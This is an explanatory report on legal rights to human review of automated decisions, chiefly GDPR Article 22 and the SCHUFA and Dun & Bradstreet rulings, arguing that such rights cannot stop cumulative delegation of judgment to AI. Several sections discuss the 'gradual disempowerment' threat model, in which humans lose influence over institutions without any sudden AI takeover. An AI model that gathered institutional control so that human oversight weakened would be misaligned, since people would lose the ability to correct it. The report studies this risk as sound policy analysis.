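# Why case-by-case rights to human review do not stop the cumulative transfer of judgment to AI

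## What a right to human review is and what cumulative delegation means

A right to human review is a person's legal claim to have a human reconsider an automated decision about them. Such rights have multiplied as software has begun to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or bail. Lawyers treat them as part of a broader right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes this as a person's claim to have a human, rather than a purely automated process, decide whether they receive a benefit or are subjected to a coercive measure. *The right to human decision*, a survey of proposals for such rights, identifies three main forms: contesting a machine's decision before a human, opting out of machine decision-making in advance, and excluding machines from a kind of decision altogether.

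The most familiar use of a right to human review is to contest a decision. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check, which gathered its data from the web, had flagged her by mistake. The error was found only because one person chose to look into the result. Taylor had to depend on that person's goodwill, whereas a right to human review would have let her demand a second look.

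A person opts out before the decision is made, as when a job applicant learns that a firm sorts applications by software and asks for a recruiter to read hers instead. Some laws let businesses choose whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. According to Min's *The ADM moment*, businesses in California that use automated technology for significant decisions must, from 1 January 2027, give notice before they use it, offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain the outcome.

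Exclusion applies without anyone having to request it. California's No Robo Bosses Act comes close to exclusion by barring employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire a worker (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). It falls short because software may still do the scoring and ranking that lead up to a dismissal.

A right to human review is different from a right to talk to a human. Ireland's new rules for telephone shopping, described in the Meath Chronicle's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026), let customers ask for a human spokesperson instead of a chatbot. The rules cover only whom the customer talks to, and that person may still be passing on a machine's decision.

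### How the right spread

The idea is older than the widespread use of machine learning. France's parliament passed a law on data processing, files and liberties in December 1977, and it entered the statute book the following month. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that appraises human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and private firms may use such a profile in these decisions, as long as it is not their only basis. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

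The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995) extended the weaker of the two French rules to the whole Union. Its Article 15 required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) identifies four conditions that all had to be met for this right to apply: a decision was made; it had legal or otherwise significant effects on the person; it was based solely on automated data processing; and the processing was used to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work or creditworthiness.

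Bygrave also recovered the European Commission's reasons for the article. The Commission worried that people would lose their influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone. It also worried that a human decision-maker may give a machine's output too much weight because it looks objective, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". That second concern is about the people who decide, whoever the applicant is, yet the article gave the remedy to the applicant. On Bygrave's reading, a member state could comply by offering the right and leaving each person to choose whether to use it, and where nobody used it the automated decisions continued. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

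Huq found that neither the French law nor the national versions of Article 15 had much practical effect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018, binds companies and public bodies directly and backs its rules with fines. Its Article 22 keeps the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. Enforcement has started to have real consequences, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with Article 22.

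The right has spread further outside Europe than its low profile suggests. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay alongside the EU among its supporters, and counts endorsements from bodies that together govern most of the world's population. Many of those endorsements are non-binding ethics guidelines, but there are binding laws too. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, cites consumer laws in several American states, an African Union convention that entered into force in June 2023, and China's 2021 data protection law, which lets people demand an explanation and reject a decision made by a machine alone. A revised Council of Europe convention requires less, protecting people against significant, solely automated decisions that take no account of their views.

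Movement towards a right to human review has been uneven. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included an opt-out in favour of a human alternative, but by late 2025 Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, described it as abandoned. Colorado repealed an AI act before it took effect and passed a narrower one, which will start on the same day as California's rules, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Australia's new duty, in force from 10 December 2026, requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in significant decisions.

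Supporters also disagree about what the right is for. Huq tested four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the reasoning itself, and effects on society at large. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. This is a serious challenge, because someone turned down by an accurate and fair machine may gain little from review by a less accurate human. But Huq's challenge, like the right he criticizes, concerns how to treat the individual whose case is being decided.

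Contesting and opting out both presuppose one decision, one affected person and one remedy. The person has to know that a machine has decided, or is about to decide, something about them, and care enough to object. If they win, a human looks at their case, but the next applicant's file goes through the software as before. Shany makes a related criticism of human rights enforcement in general, arguing that a process built around individual victims is largely ineffective against the harms of AI because they are often dispersed and hard to see. Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, proposed an entitlement for communities as well as individuals, meant to protect certain human abilities, including the ability to make our own decisions. Legislators have mostly kept to individual claims.

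### Judging and signing off

All these rights guarantee that a human is involved, but it matters what the human does. Suppose two benefits officers receive the same recommendation from the same program. One opens the file, compares the income figures with the claimant's letter, considers whether the rule fits the case, and agrees with the program. The other clicks "approve" without reading anything. Both officers issue the same decision under a human name, but only the first has judged, which means weighing the reasons in a case and answering for the conclusion. The second has signed off, formally issuing a decision that nobody weighed.

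Lawyers saw this problem early. Bygrave argued that a decision can count as "solely" automated under the 1995 directive, even when an organisation formally ascribes it to a person, if nobody actively assessed the machine's result first. This is difficult to prove, because an auditor who looks only at outcomes cannot tell the two officers apart as long as the program is right. Their outcomes can differ when the program is wrong, because the first officer has some chance of noticing the error.

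A power to intervene does not ensure that a person exercises judgment. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes a 2018 letter from a lawyer for Amazon about a fired warehouse worker in Baltimore. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Both statements can be true if supervisors have the authority to override dismissals but never review them.

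California's legislators have tried to require independent human review by law. From 1 July 2027, a human reviewer must verify the software's conclusion independently, using information from outside the system, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a summary for employers. This is a better test than a signature, because a reviewer who has only the software's own numbers can do little more than redo its calculations. However, the software still selects which workers come up for review.

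People choose a program's data, target and thresholds, so one could argue that humans judge in every case. Huq comes close to this view when he argues that the dispute is about when humans take part, not whether they do. He is right that the line between human and machine decisions is blurrier than it looks. But the designer of a benefits program decides in advance how to treat claimants of a certain description. She never meets the claimant whose circumstances the description leaves out, and weighing those circumstances is a large part of what people want from a human reviewer.

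### Cumulative delegation and gradual disempowerment

Cumulative delegation is the combined effect of many separate transfers of judgment to AI, by many actors, over time. For example, a county might hand over the first assessment of benefit claims, an insurer its damage estimates, and a university the ranking of applicants. Cumulative delegation also includes cases where officials keep their titles and still sign decisions, but approve the AI's output without reading it. It isn't bad by definition, since the transfers may make decisions faster and more accurate, and some of the human judgment they replace may have been poor. But the total has features that no single transfer has, such as how much judging humans still do across all institutions.

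The best-known account of where this could lead is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts this gradual process with the more familiar picture of a sudden AI takeover. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People deliberately control these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems have also always needed people, which the paper suggests may matter more. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. It is easy to overlook how much depends on that need, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

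Competition starts the process. A firm that keeps strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, and states face the same pressure from other states. Firms and states that resist fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues add that even before automation arrives, people and firms stop investing in skills that it may soon make redundant.

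As institutions delegate more judgment to AI, fewer humans work inside them. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and police and soldiers can refuse an order. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security services, which has somewhat limited what they could do to the population those people came from. An automated administration would not have this limit built in.

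With fewer people inside institutions, the feedback that kept those institutions responsive weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources. Their governments depend less on citizens' taxes and so can be more independent of citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might go the same way. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them what to enact, how to word it and what the existing law is. Trouble in one system would also spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape policy. All of this could happen even if every AI did just what its operator asked.

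The case rests on incentives and historical parallels, not measurements, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The oil comparison supports the claim that governments listen less to people they need less, but it cannot show what happens when a state hardly needs people at all, because oil states still rely on human officials. The most speculative step is the last one, from lost influence to a permanent catastrophe and possibly extinction.

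Cumulative delegation changes who weighs the reasons for decisions, and it can occur without disempowerment, which is the loss of the ability to affect outcomes. A society might delegate a great deal and keep both the power and the skill to take the work back. It might also become rich and well run while hardly anyone in it made important judgments. Whether that would be a loss is a separate question from whether it would be dangerous.

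### Decisions about nobody in particular

Individuals could never bring claims over some of the judgments at stake. Kulveit and colleagues mention drafting legislation, making investment decisions and, in passing, research, mostly as things that AI may take over rather than as settled practice. Setting public budgets is another example. If a council let software divide its money between road repairs and libraries, the result would affect every resident, but none could point to a decision about them personally. Bygrave's conditions would not be met, because the software would not evaluate anyone's personal aspects and the decision would not target a particular person. The same is true of a funding agency that lets a model choose which diseases to study. A right to contest or opt out gives nobody a case to bring against such choices, but an exclusion rule could cover them because it needs no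 complainant.

People can take back a delegation of this kind by other means. Huq reports that in 2018 community pressure led the city of Flint, Michigan, to stop using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The city returned to human choices, which found far fewer defective pipes. Many were left in the ground as a result, which suggests that returning decisions to people is not always worth the harm it causes.

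Suppose every use of AI is acceptable and everyone who asks for a human reviewer gets one. Could people collectively still stop making judgments themselves? If so, what might prevent this besides rights that apply to individual cases?

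## How acceptable single delegations add up to a loss nobody decided on

The argument that people could stop judging even though every use of AI is acceptable has four premises:

1. A right to human review tests each delegation by its effect on the person the decision is about.
2. Every delegation in a long series can pass that test.
3. The series can leave humans judging almost nothing.
4. That outcome is objectionable for a reason other than bad effects on those persons.

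If all four are true, rights to human review do not prevent the objectionable outcome, even when every agency and company observes them perfectly.

Premise 1 follows from how the right works, since a reviewer looks at one claimant's case and has no reason to ask how many other offices use similar programs. A delegation passes the test if the claimant is no worse off than under a human decision, because the program is at least as accurate and fair and a human will look again on request. Huq's "well-calibrated machine decision" would pass easily.

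The argument is about what could happen, so one plausible series of delegations is enough to support premises 2 and 3. Showing that such a series is under way would take evidence about real institutions. Even if the conclusion holds, rights to human review may be well worth having for other reasons. Premise 4 is the most contestable because it implies that an outcome can be bad even if nobody has fared badly, and it needs a separate defence.

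### An invented example

Imagine a country with 100 public agencies that each make 10,000 decisions a year about individuals. At first, human officers make all of them. Then, one after another, the agencies adopt an AI that is more accurate than the officers. Every agency tells people about the AI and gives a full human review to anyone who asks. Suppose 2% ask, and the reviewers change the outcome in 10% of those cases.

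| Agencies using the AI | Cases a human judges each year | Outcomes that reviewers change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 1 | 990,200 | 20 |
| 50 | 510,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

By the end, humans judge 20,000 of 1,000,000 cases and change 0.2% of all outcomes. No agency has broken any rule. Each reviews 200 cases a year and corrects 20 outcomes, and its switch to AI reduced the human-judged share of all cases by less than one percentage point. An auditor who visited every agency would find accurate decisions and a working review desk at each.

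The 2% is an assumption, and the real rate is an empirical question, but the result does not depend much on it. If 10% of people asked for review, the AI would still decide nine cases in ten. For humans to judge half the cases, 500,000 people a year would have to ask, and the agencies would need about half their old workforce to review them. The example also assumes, optimistically, that every reviewer really judges the case. If half of them only approve what the program recommends, humans judge only 10,000 cases at the 2% rate.

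The right could have an indirect effect, because reviews cost money and an agency that expected many requests might decide to keep its officers. This would only work if a lot of people asked for reviews, though, and people have less reason to ask the more accurate the program is.

### How small steps reach a place nobody chose

Economists and philosophers studied this pattern long before anyone applied it to AI. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that in the 1950s a passenger railway was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all seasons and weather. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little to continue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, used the case in a 1966 article on what he called the "tyranny of small decisions".

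Kahn attributed the outcome to the size of the decisions. Each traveller decided about one trip, while the railway had to decide whether to maintain a line for years. The railway's decision reflected the sum of the travellers' choices, but nobody asked the travellers about the line. A hundred people who each choose a small option would not necessarily have voted for the combined result. Kahn thought consumers could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

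Accumulated delegations also change later choices. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a retelling of Kahn's idea, describes how cars and planes made passenger trains unprofitable, which drove away new capital and good managers. The trains got worse, and driving became the sensible choice even for people who might have preferred a decent railway. Delegation could work similarly. By the time 60 of the 100 agencies have automated, there may be fewer experienced officers to hire, and the next agency may be comparing the AI with a human service that is slower and less accurate than the one the first agency gave up. Later delegations would then pass the test in premise 2 more easily, partly because of the earlier ones.

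The railway example supports the idea that individually sensible choices can remove something people valued. It does not prove that closing the line was a mistake, because the dismayed commuters might still have refused to pay what the service cost. It also does not support premise 4. The commuters lost something they wanted for their own use, a reliable way in and out of town, so the bad effects fell on particular people.

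A puzzle that the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990 suggests that having someone look at all the delegations together may not be enough to prevent the loss. In the version that Philosophy, et cetera (2011) gives, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Setting 0 is painless, and a high setting such as 1,000 is excruciating. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each time he prefers to take the money. If he always does, he ends up in agony and would give back everything he had earned to return to 0.

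Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, explain why this is hard to dismiss as simple foolishness. The man prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up the dial, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice count such circular preferences as irrational, but each preference seems ordinary. Quinn thought that most of us are like this in some way. His example, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), was eating, where one more bite never makes us look fatter but many bites do.

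Unlike the railway's passengers, the self-torturer acts alone, knows about the whole series in advance and wants to avoid its outcome. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on competition or ignorance. In the invented country, a single ministry that approved the hundred adoptions one at a time, each on its merits, could reach the same 2%.

Some philosophers think the self-torturer has missed a stopping point. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, who imagine letting the man try the settings many times and recording how he describes them. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. Expected pain would therefore rise with some steps, and eventually the money would stop making up for it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle can arise without hidden information. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent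 chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces the same trade-off each time, and nothing marks the next cigarette as the one to refuse.

Delegation is easier to track than pain, because anyone with the right records can count how many cases humans still judge, but the count doesn't show when a government should stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman use the term "vague projects" for aims that people achieve at no definite moment. They solve Quinn's puzzle by applying the ordinary rule that people should take the means to their ends to such projects. Keeping up a society in which people judge seems to be a vague project, since no single agency's switch to AI would end it. On this approach, a government that wanted to keep such a society couldn't rely on comparing each step with the one before. It would need a plan for the whole series, which a reviewer deciding one claimant's case can't make.

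A case from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* comes closest to showing the flaw in a test applied to one act at a time. As Nefsky presents it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together the turns leave him in excruciating pain. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without his own turn.

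Suppose the victim had a right to stop any turn of the dial that made him feel worse. He could never use it, because no single turn would make him feel worse, and he would still end up in agony. A right to human review has a similar gap if each delegation leaves the person concerned no worse off. But the outcome is terrible for Parfit's victim, whereas most claimants in the invented country are better off because the AI makes fewer mistakes. Parfit shows that a step-by-step test can miss a harm to somebody. That is easier to accept than premise 4, which concerns a loss that may not harm anybody.

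### Can innocent steps add up to a wrong?

Delegations that are each innocent can still add up to a harmful total, even though the total consists of nothing else. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that depends on the fish in a small lake. Taking one extra fish makes no difference to whether the stock can recover, but if several dozen people each take one, the stock crashes and everyone suffers.

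The objector could answer that somebody in the village must then have done something wrong. Perhaps so, but that is consistent with the argument about delegation. Premise 2 requires only that each delegation treats the person being decided about acceptably. The delegation may still be wrong for another reason, just as a factory can treat every customer well while polluting a river. "Acceptable" therefore has to mean acceptable by the standard set by the right to review, because premise 2 would be much harder to defend if the word meant acceptable in every respect.

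Kagan argues that steps that seem harmless carry an expected harm. In many cases, he thinks, most acts make no difference but some act triggers a large one. His main example is buying a chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 each time 25 chickens have sold. A shopper then has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 more chickens, an average of one chicken's suffering per purchase. In general, if *n* people act and together produce a total harm *B* and a total benefit *g*, each act brings a benefit of *g/n* and a 1 in *n* chance of causing *B*. The expected value of each act is *g/n* − *B/n*, which is negative whenever *B* is greater than *g*.

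Kagan instead denies that the torturers' case is possible. If we ask the victim at every setting whether he is in pain, he says no at 0 and yes at the top setting. His answer must therefore change at some step, and Kagan argues that he must have felt a difference there. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects the general claim, holding that in some cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. Gunnemyr argues that a threshold may exist without the victim being able to perceive it. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a reply to Nefsky in Philosophy, et cetera, supports Kagan, arguing that either many of the acts each do a little harm or a few do a lot, and that the expected harm is much the same either way.

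The argument about delegation does not depend on settling this dispute. Suppose, extending the invented example, that the national college for training officers closes once 60 agencies have automated. An agency that doesn't know how many others will switch must allow for a small chance that its own switch will close the college. If Kagan is right, this is a reason for it to hold back. But that reason would never come up in a claimant's review, because the college's future has nothing to do with whether the agency got her income right. Kagan's theory would therefore strengthen the case against relying on review rights, since each delegation would carry an expected harm that is left out of the review.

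Kagan concedes that if a shopper somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, buying the 67th would trigger no extra order and the expected harm would be zero. This concession is more worrying in practice, because agencies could easily be in the same position. If budgets are tight and the AI is better, an agency may be confident that the other 99 will automate regardless of what it does. The college will then close even if that agency holds back. All 100 agencies can reason this way and be correct.

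The formula can also favour delegation. If the total benefit is greater than the total harm, the expected value of each step is positive and Kagan would not object to any of them. Premise 4 is that the outcome is objectionable, not that it is worse overall. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that a million more accurate decisions a year are worth the loss. That position is reasonable, but it depends on weighing the total benefit against the total harm, which people reviewing a single case never do.

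Single steps could also be faulted by dividing the blame, so that each of the 100 agencies answers for 1% of the loss, but Kagan rejects this method. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. Crediting each rescuer with five lives would justify the fifth in joining the group, where he adds nothing, instead of saving one person elsewhere. A person's share of a result has no particular connection to what that person's act changed. Even if each agency did bear 1% of the blame, a right to human review would not help anyone hold it responsible, because the right belongs to the claimant, whose own case went well.

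Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Nefsky asks why an act that changes nothing should count as part of the set. She discusses Christopher Kutz's view, on which this depends on whether the person intends to contribute to a joint project. That view fits the torturers but not the agencies, which automate to shorten their own queues. Kutz recognises that some harms arise without such an intention, and calls them "unstructured".

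Nefsky's later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), offers a more promising explanation of why an agency might have reason to hold back. She argues that merely taking part in a good cause is not enough, because one could do that by holding up a banner. Similarly, an agency could publish a statement praising human judgment while automating every decision it makes. Nefsky holds that an act can make real progress towards an outcome without being the act that makes the difference. An agency that kept some of its cases for officers might help sustain human judgment in this way. It would have to do so for its own reasons, however, since claimants who are happy with the AI's decisions will not demand it.

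### How far judgment has already moved

These cases show that a series of acceptable steps could leave humans judging very little, but the evidence from courts suggests that judges had not handed much of their judgment to AI by the end of 2025. Researchers asked 502 randomly selected US federal judges about their use of AI, and 112 replied. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 61.6% of those who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 17% did so weekly and 5.4% daily.

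Most of this use falls short of delegating judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that judges and their staff use AI mainly for legal research. Some also use it to draft jury instructions, summaries of a case's procedural history and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A judge who asks AI for a list of precedents can still weigh them herself. If AI also writes her summary of the case and her questions for the parties, it has more influence over what she weighs, though she is still responsible for the conclusion. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* quotes the researchers as saying that AI was "not yet a routine, embedded part" of most judges' decision-making.

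Even judges who are keen to use generative AI set limits on it. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on 13 interviews with state and federal judges in October and November 2025. Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that all of those judges used generative AI and found it most helpful for administrative work such as drafting speeches. They insisted that it should only speed up certain tasks. Interviews with early adopters are evidence of how enthusiasts think, but not of how common their habits are.

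The figures may well rise. The survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), found that 38% of judges used AI daily or weekly outside work, compared with 22.4% at work, and that judges who used it privately were more likely to use it in their job. One in three judges allowed its use in their chambers, while 20% formally prohibited it. The answers are also a year old, and AI has become much more capable since. However, judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, in which case the survey overstates use.

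Federal judges are also among the people least likely to give up judging. They have secure jobs, sign their decisions and often publish their reasons. A benefits office has many more cases and much less time for each, and journal referees usually work anonymously. A low figure for judges is therefore weak evidence about public administration or peer review, where people could have delegated more. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that human decisions still guided most economic activity and that people had handed a small number of choices to algorithms, for example in trading and logistics. They offered this as a general observation and did not measure it.

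Better measurements exist for private life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to believe falsehoods, hand over their moral judgments to the AI, or let it take decisions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged.

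The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in only 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases of handing over moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 carrying a serious risk of distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk in one of the three categories, compared with under 1% for software development.

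Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. This fits premise 2 well, because it suggests people can be content with each exchange while handing over more than they would want to on reflection. Moderate and severe risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations with user feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. They argue that small instances compound over time, but they could not observe this because they studied single conversations.

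The study does not measure cumulative delegation. A person who asks Claude for a fair assessment and gets one would not count as disempowered, even if she never assessed anything herself again. Sharma and colleagues compare this to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, which they do not regard as disempowering in itself. By their measure, the 100 agencies with accurate AI would score close to zero for disempowerment. Low rates of harm in chatbot use can therefore coexist with a great deal of delegation.

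### Would the series run to the end?

If delegation is still limited, the case for premise 3 rests on reasons to expect more of it. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that once AI makes better decisions than people do, it becomes irrational for them to decide for themselves. This would be true even if the AI always acted in their interests. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot manage their own affairs. The comparison shows how benevolent the loss could be, but a conservatorship begins when somebody finds that a particular person needs a guardian, and nobody would have to make such a finding about humanity. Krook also assumes that AI will surpass people at a wide range of tasks and that no benefit could make up for lost autonomy, so readers who doubt the second assumption may find the prospect less alarming.

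Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated what happens when institutions treat human deliberation as a burden. In the model, human capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to contest decisions, along with rules that direct attention to high-impact problems, delayed this to between 25 and 35 years but did not prevent it. This result matches the conclusion of the four-premise argument, but the dates come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data about any government. The simulation therefore illustrates how the loss could happen but adds no evidence that it will.

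*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), by Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, presents the most direct challenge. It criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for considering only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating the public as onlookers. People have fought back against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions.

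This is a good reason to doubt that delegation will proceed smoothly everywhere until humans judge almost nothing. It does not refute premise 3, which is only that the series can end that way. Jedlička's examples also involve people with an obvious grievance, usually the loss of their livelihood. Claimants who get faster and more accurate decisions have no such grievance, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that growing prosperity could hide a loss of influence. The officers who lose their work do have a grievance, and Jedlička notes that the workers AI affects are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations were. But if they succeeded, it would be through strikes and politics, as when the residents of Flint pressed their city to drop its pipe-finding software, and not through an individual's right to have a case reviewed.

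Even a long series of delegations need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the authority to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Unlike the self-torturer, who can never turn his dial back, a parliament could order the 100 agencies to return their cases to human officers. But each agency's staff, who had been reviewing fewer than one case per working day, would then have to make 10,000 decisions a year.

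## What EU law gives the individual and what it requires of the system

In the invented country, each agency owed claimants only a human review on request. European Union law goes further. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids some automated decisions even if nobody objects, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them. If either law guaranteed a minimum amount of human judgment, this report's argument would fail in Europe.

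### The parts of Article 22

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Under the ruling, Article 22 applies only when three conditions all hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

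The dispute was mainly about what counts as a decision. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. After a lender turned down a woman known as OQ, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. On that view, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation, because a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court addressed this problem by holding that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time.

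The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign off on an automated score. But it does not cover every score. If a bank's staff actually weigh the score against other evidence and often depart from it, the ruling gives little reason to treat the score itself as the decision.

National courts and regulators have mostly been left to decide what "solely" means. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) compares their decisions. Two from 2021 depended on whether people made their own judgments or merely approved the software's output. A Portuguese university wanted to use software that scored how likely students were to be cheating in online exams, and argued that professors would decide whether to investigate. The Portuguese regulator rejected this argument because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and would probably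 confirm them in most cases. The Spanish regulator accepted that Caixabank's customer profiling fell outside Article 22 because the bank's employees used the profiles to make their own decisions on credit and prices.

The food delivery company Foodinho raised another defence in the Italian regulator's case against it, arguing that its system was not solely automated because employees had configured the parameters by hand. The regulator disagreed because nobody looked at individual cases once the system was running. On this reading of the law, designing a program does not amount to judging every case it handles.

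The third condition, a serious effect, excludes many everyday uses of software. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that automatic fines for drivers at Ola, a competitor of Uber, were serious enough, but that Uber's allocation of rides was not, because losing one ride has only a short-term effect. The court also found Uber's temporary suspensions for suspected fraud not serious enough, because it considered them reversible.

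A decision that meets all three conditions is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The Court held in SCHUFA that a law authorising automated decisions must provide for the same rights. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

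To contest a decision, people need to know how the organisation reached it. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The full ruling, published by the free online law library BAILII, describes how a mobile phone company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer called CK a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet later told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

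The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could show how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access when a trade secret was involved.

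### A prohibition nobody has to invoke

Before the SCHUFA judgment, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR bans certain decisions or only lets people object to them. Bygrave read the 1995 directive as allowing member states to leave it to each person to use the right. In that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 contains a "prohibition in principle", which individuals do not need to invoke. Mike argues that a right to object would have put the burden on the people least able to carry it, since they would have had to find out about a decision and object before any protection applied.

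Article 22's prohibition on decisions made by AI alone is the best reply to the charge that European law offers only a case-by-case right. In the invented country, humans judged 20,000 of 1,000,000 cases because only 2% of claimants asked for a review. If Article 22 had no exceptions and all the decisions had serious effects, an agency would break the law as soon as it let the AI decide alone, even if its claimants were satisfied. Humans would have to take a meaningful part in all 1,000,000 cases, however many claimants asked for a review.

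The exceptions to the ban undo much of this. The country's parliament could pass a law that lets the first agency automate and gives claimants a human review on request, then do the same for the other 99. Humans would again be judging 20,000 cases. Companies can also automate by relying on a contract or on consent. Each exception replaces the ban with a right to human review, the kind of right that Article 22 seemed to improve on.

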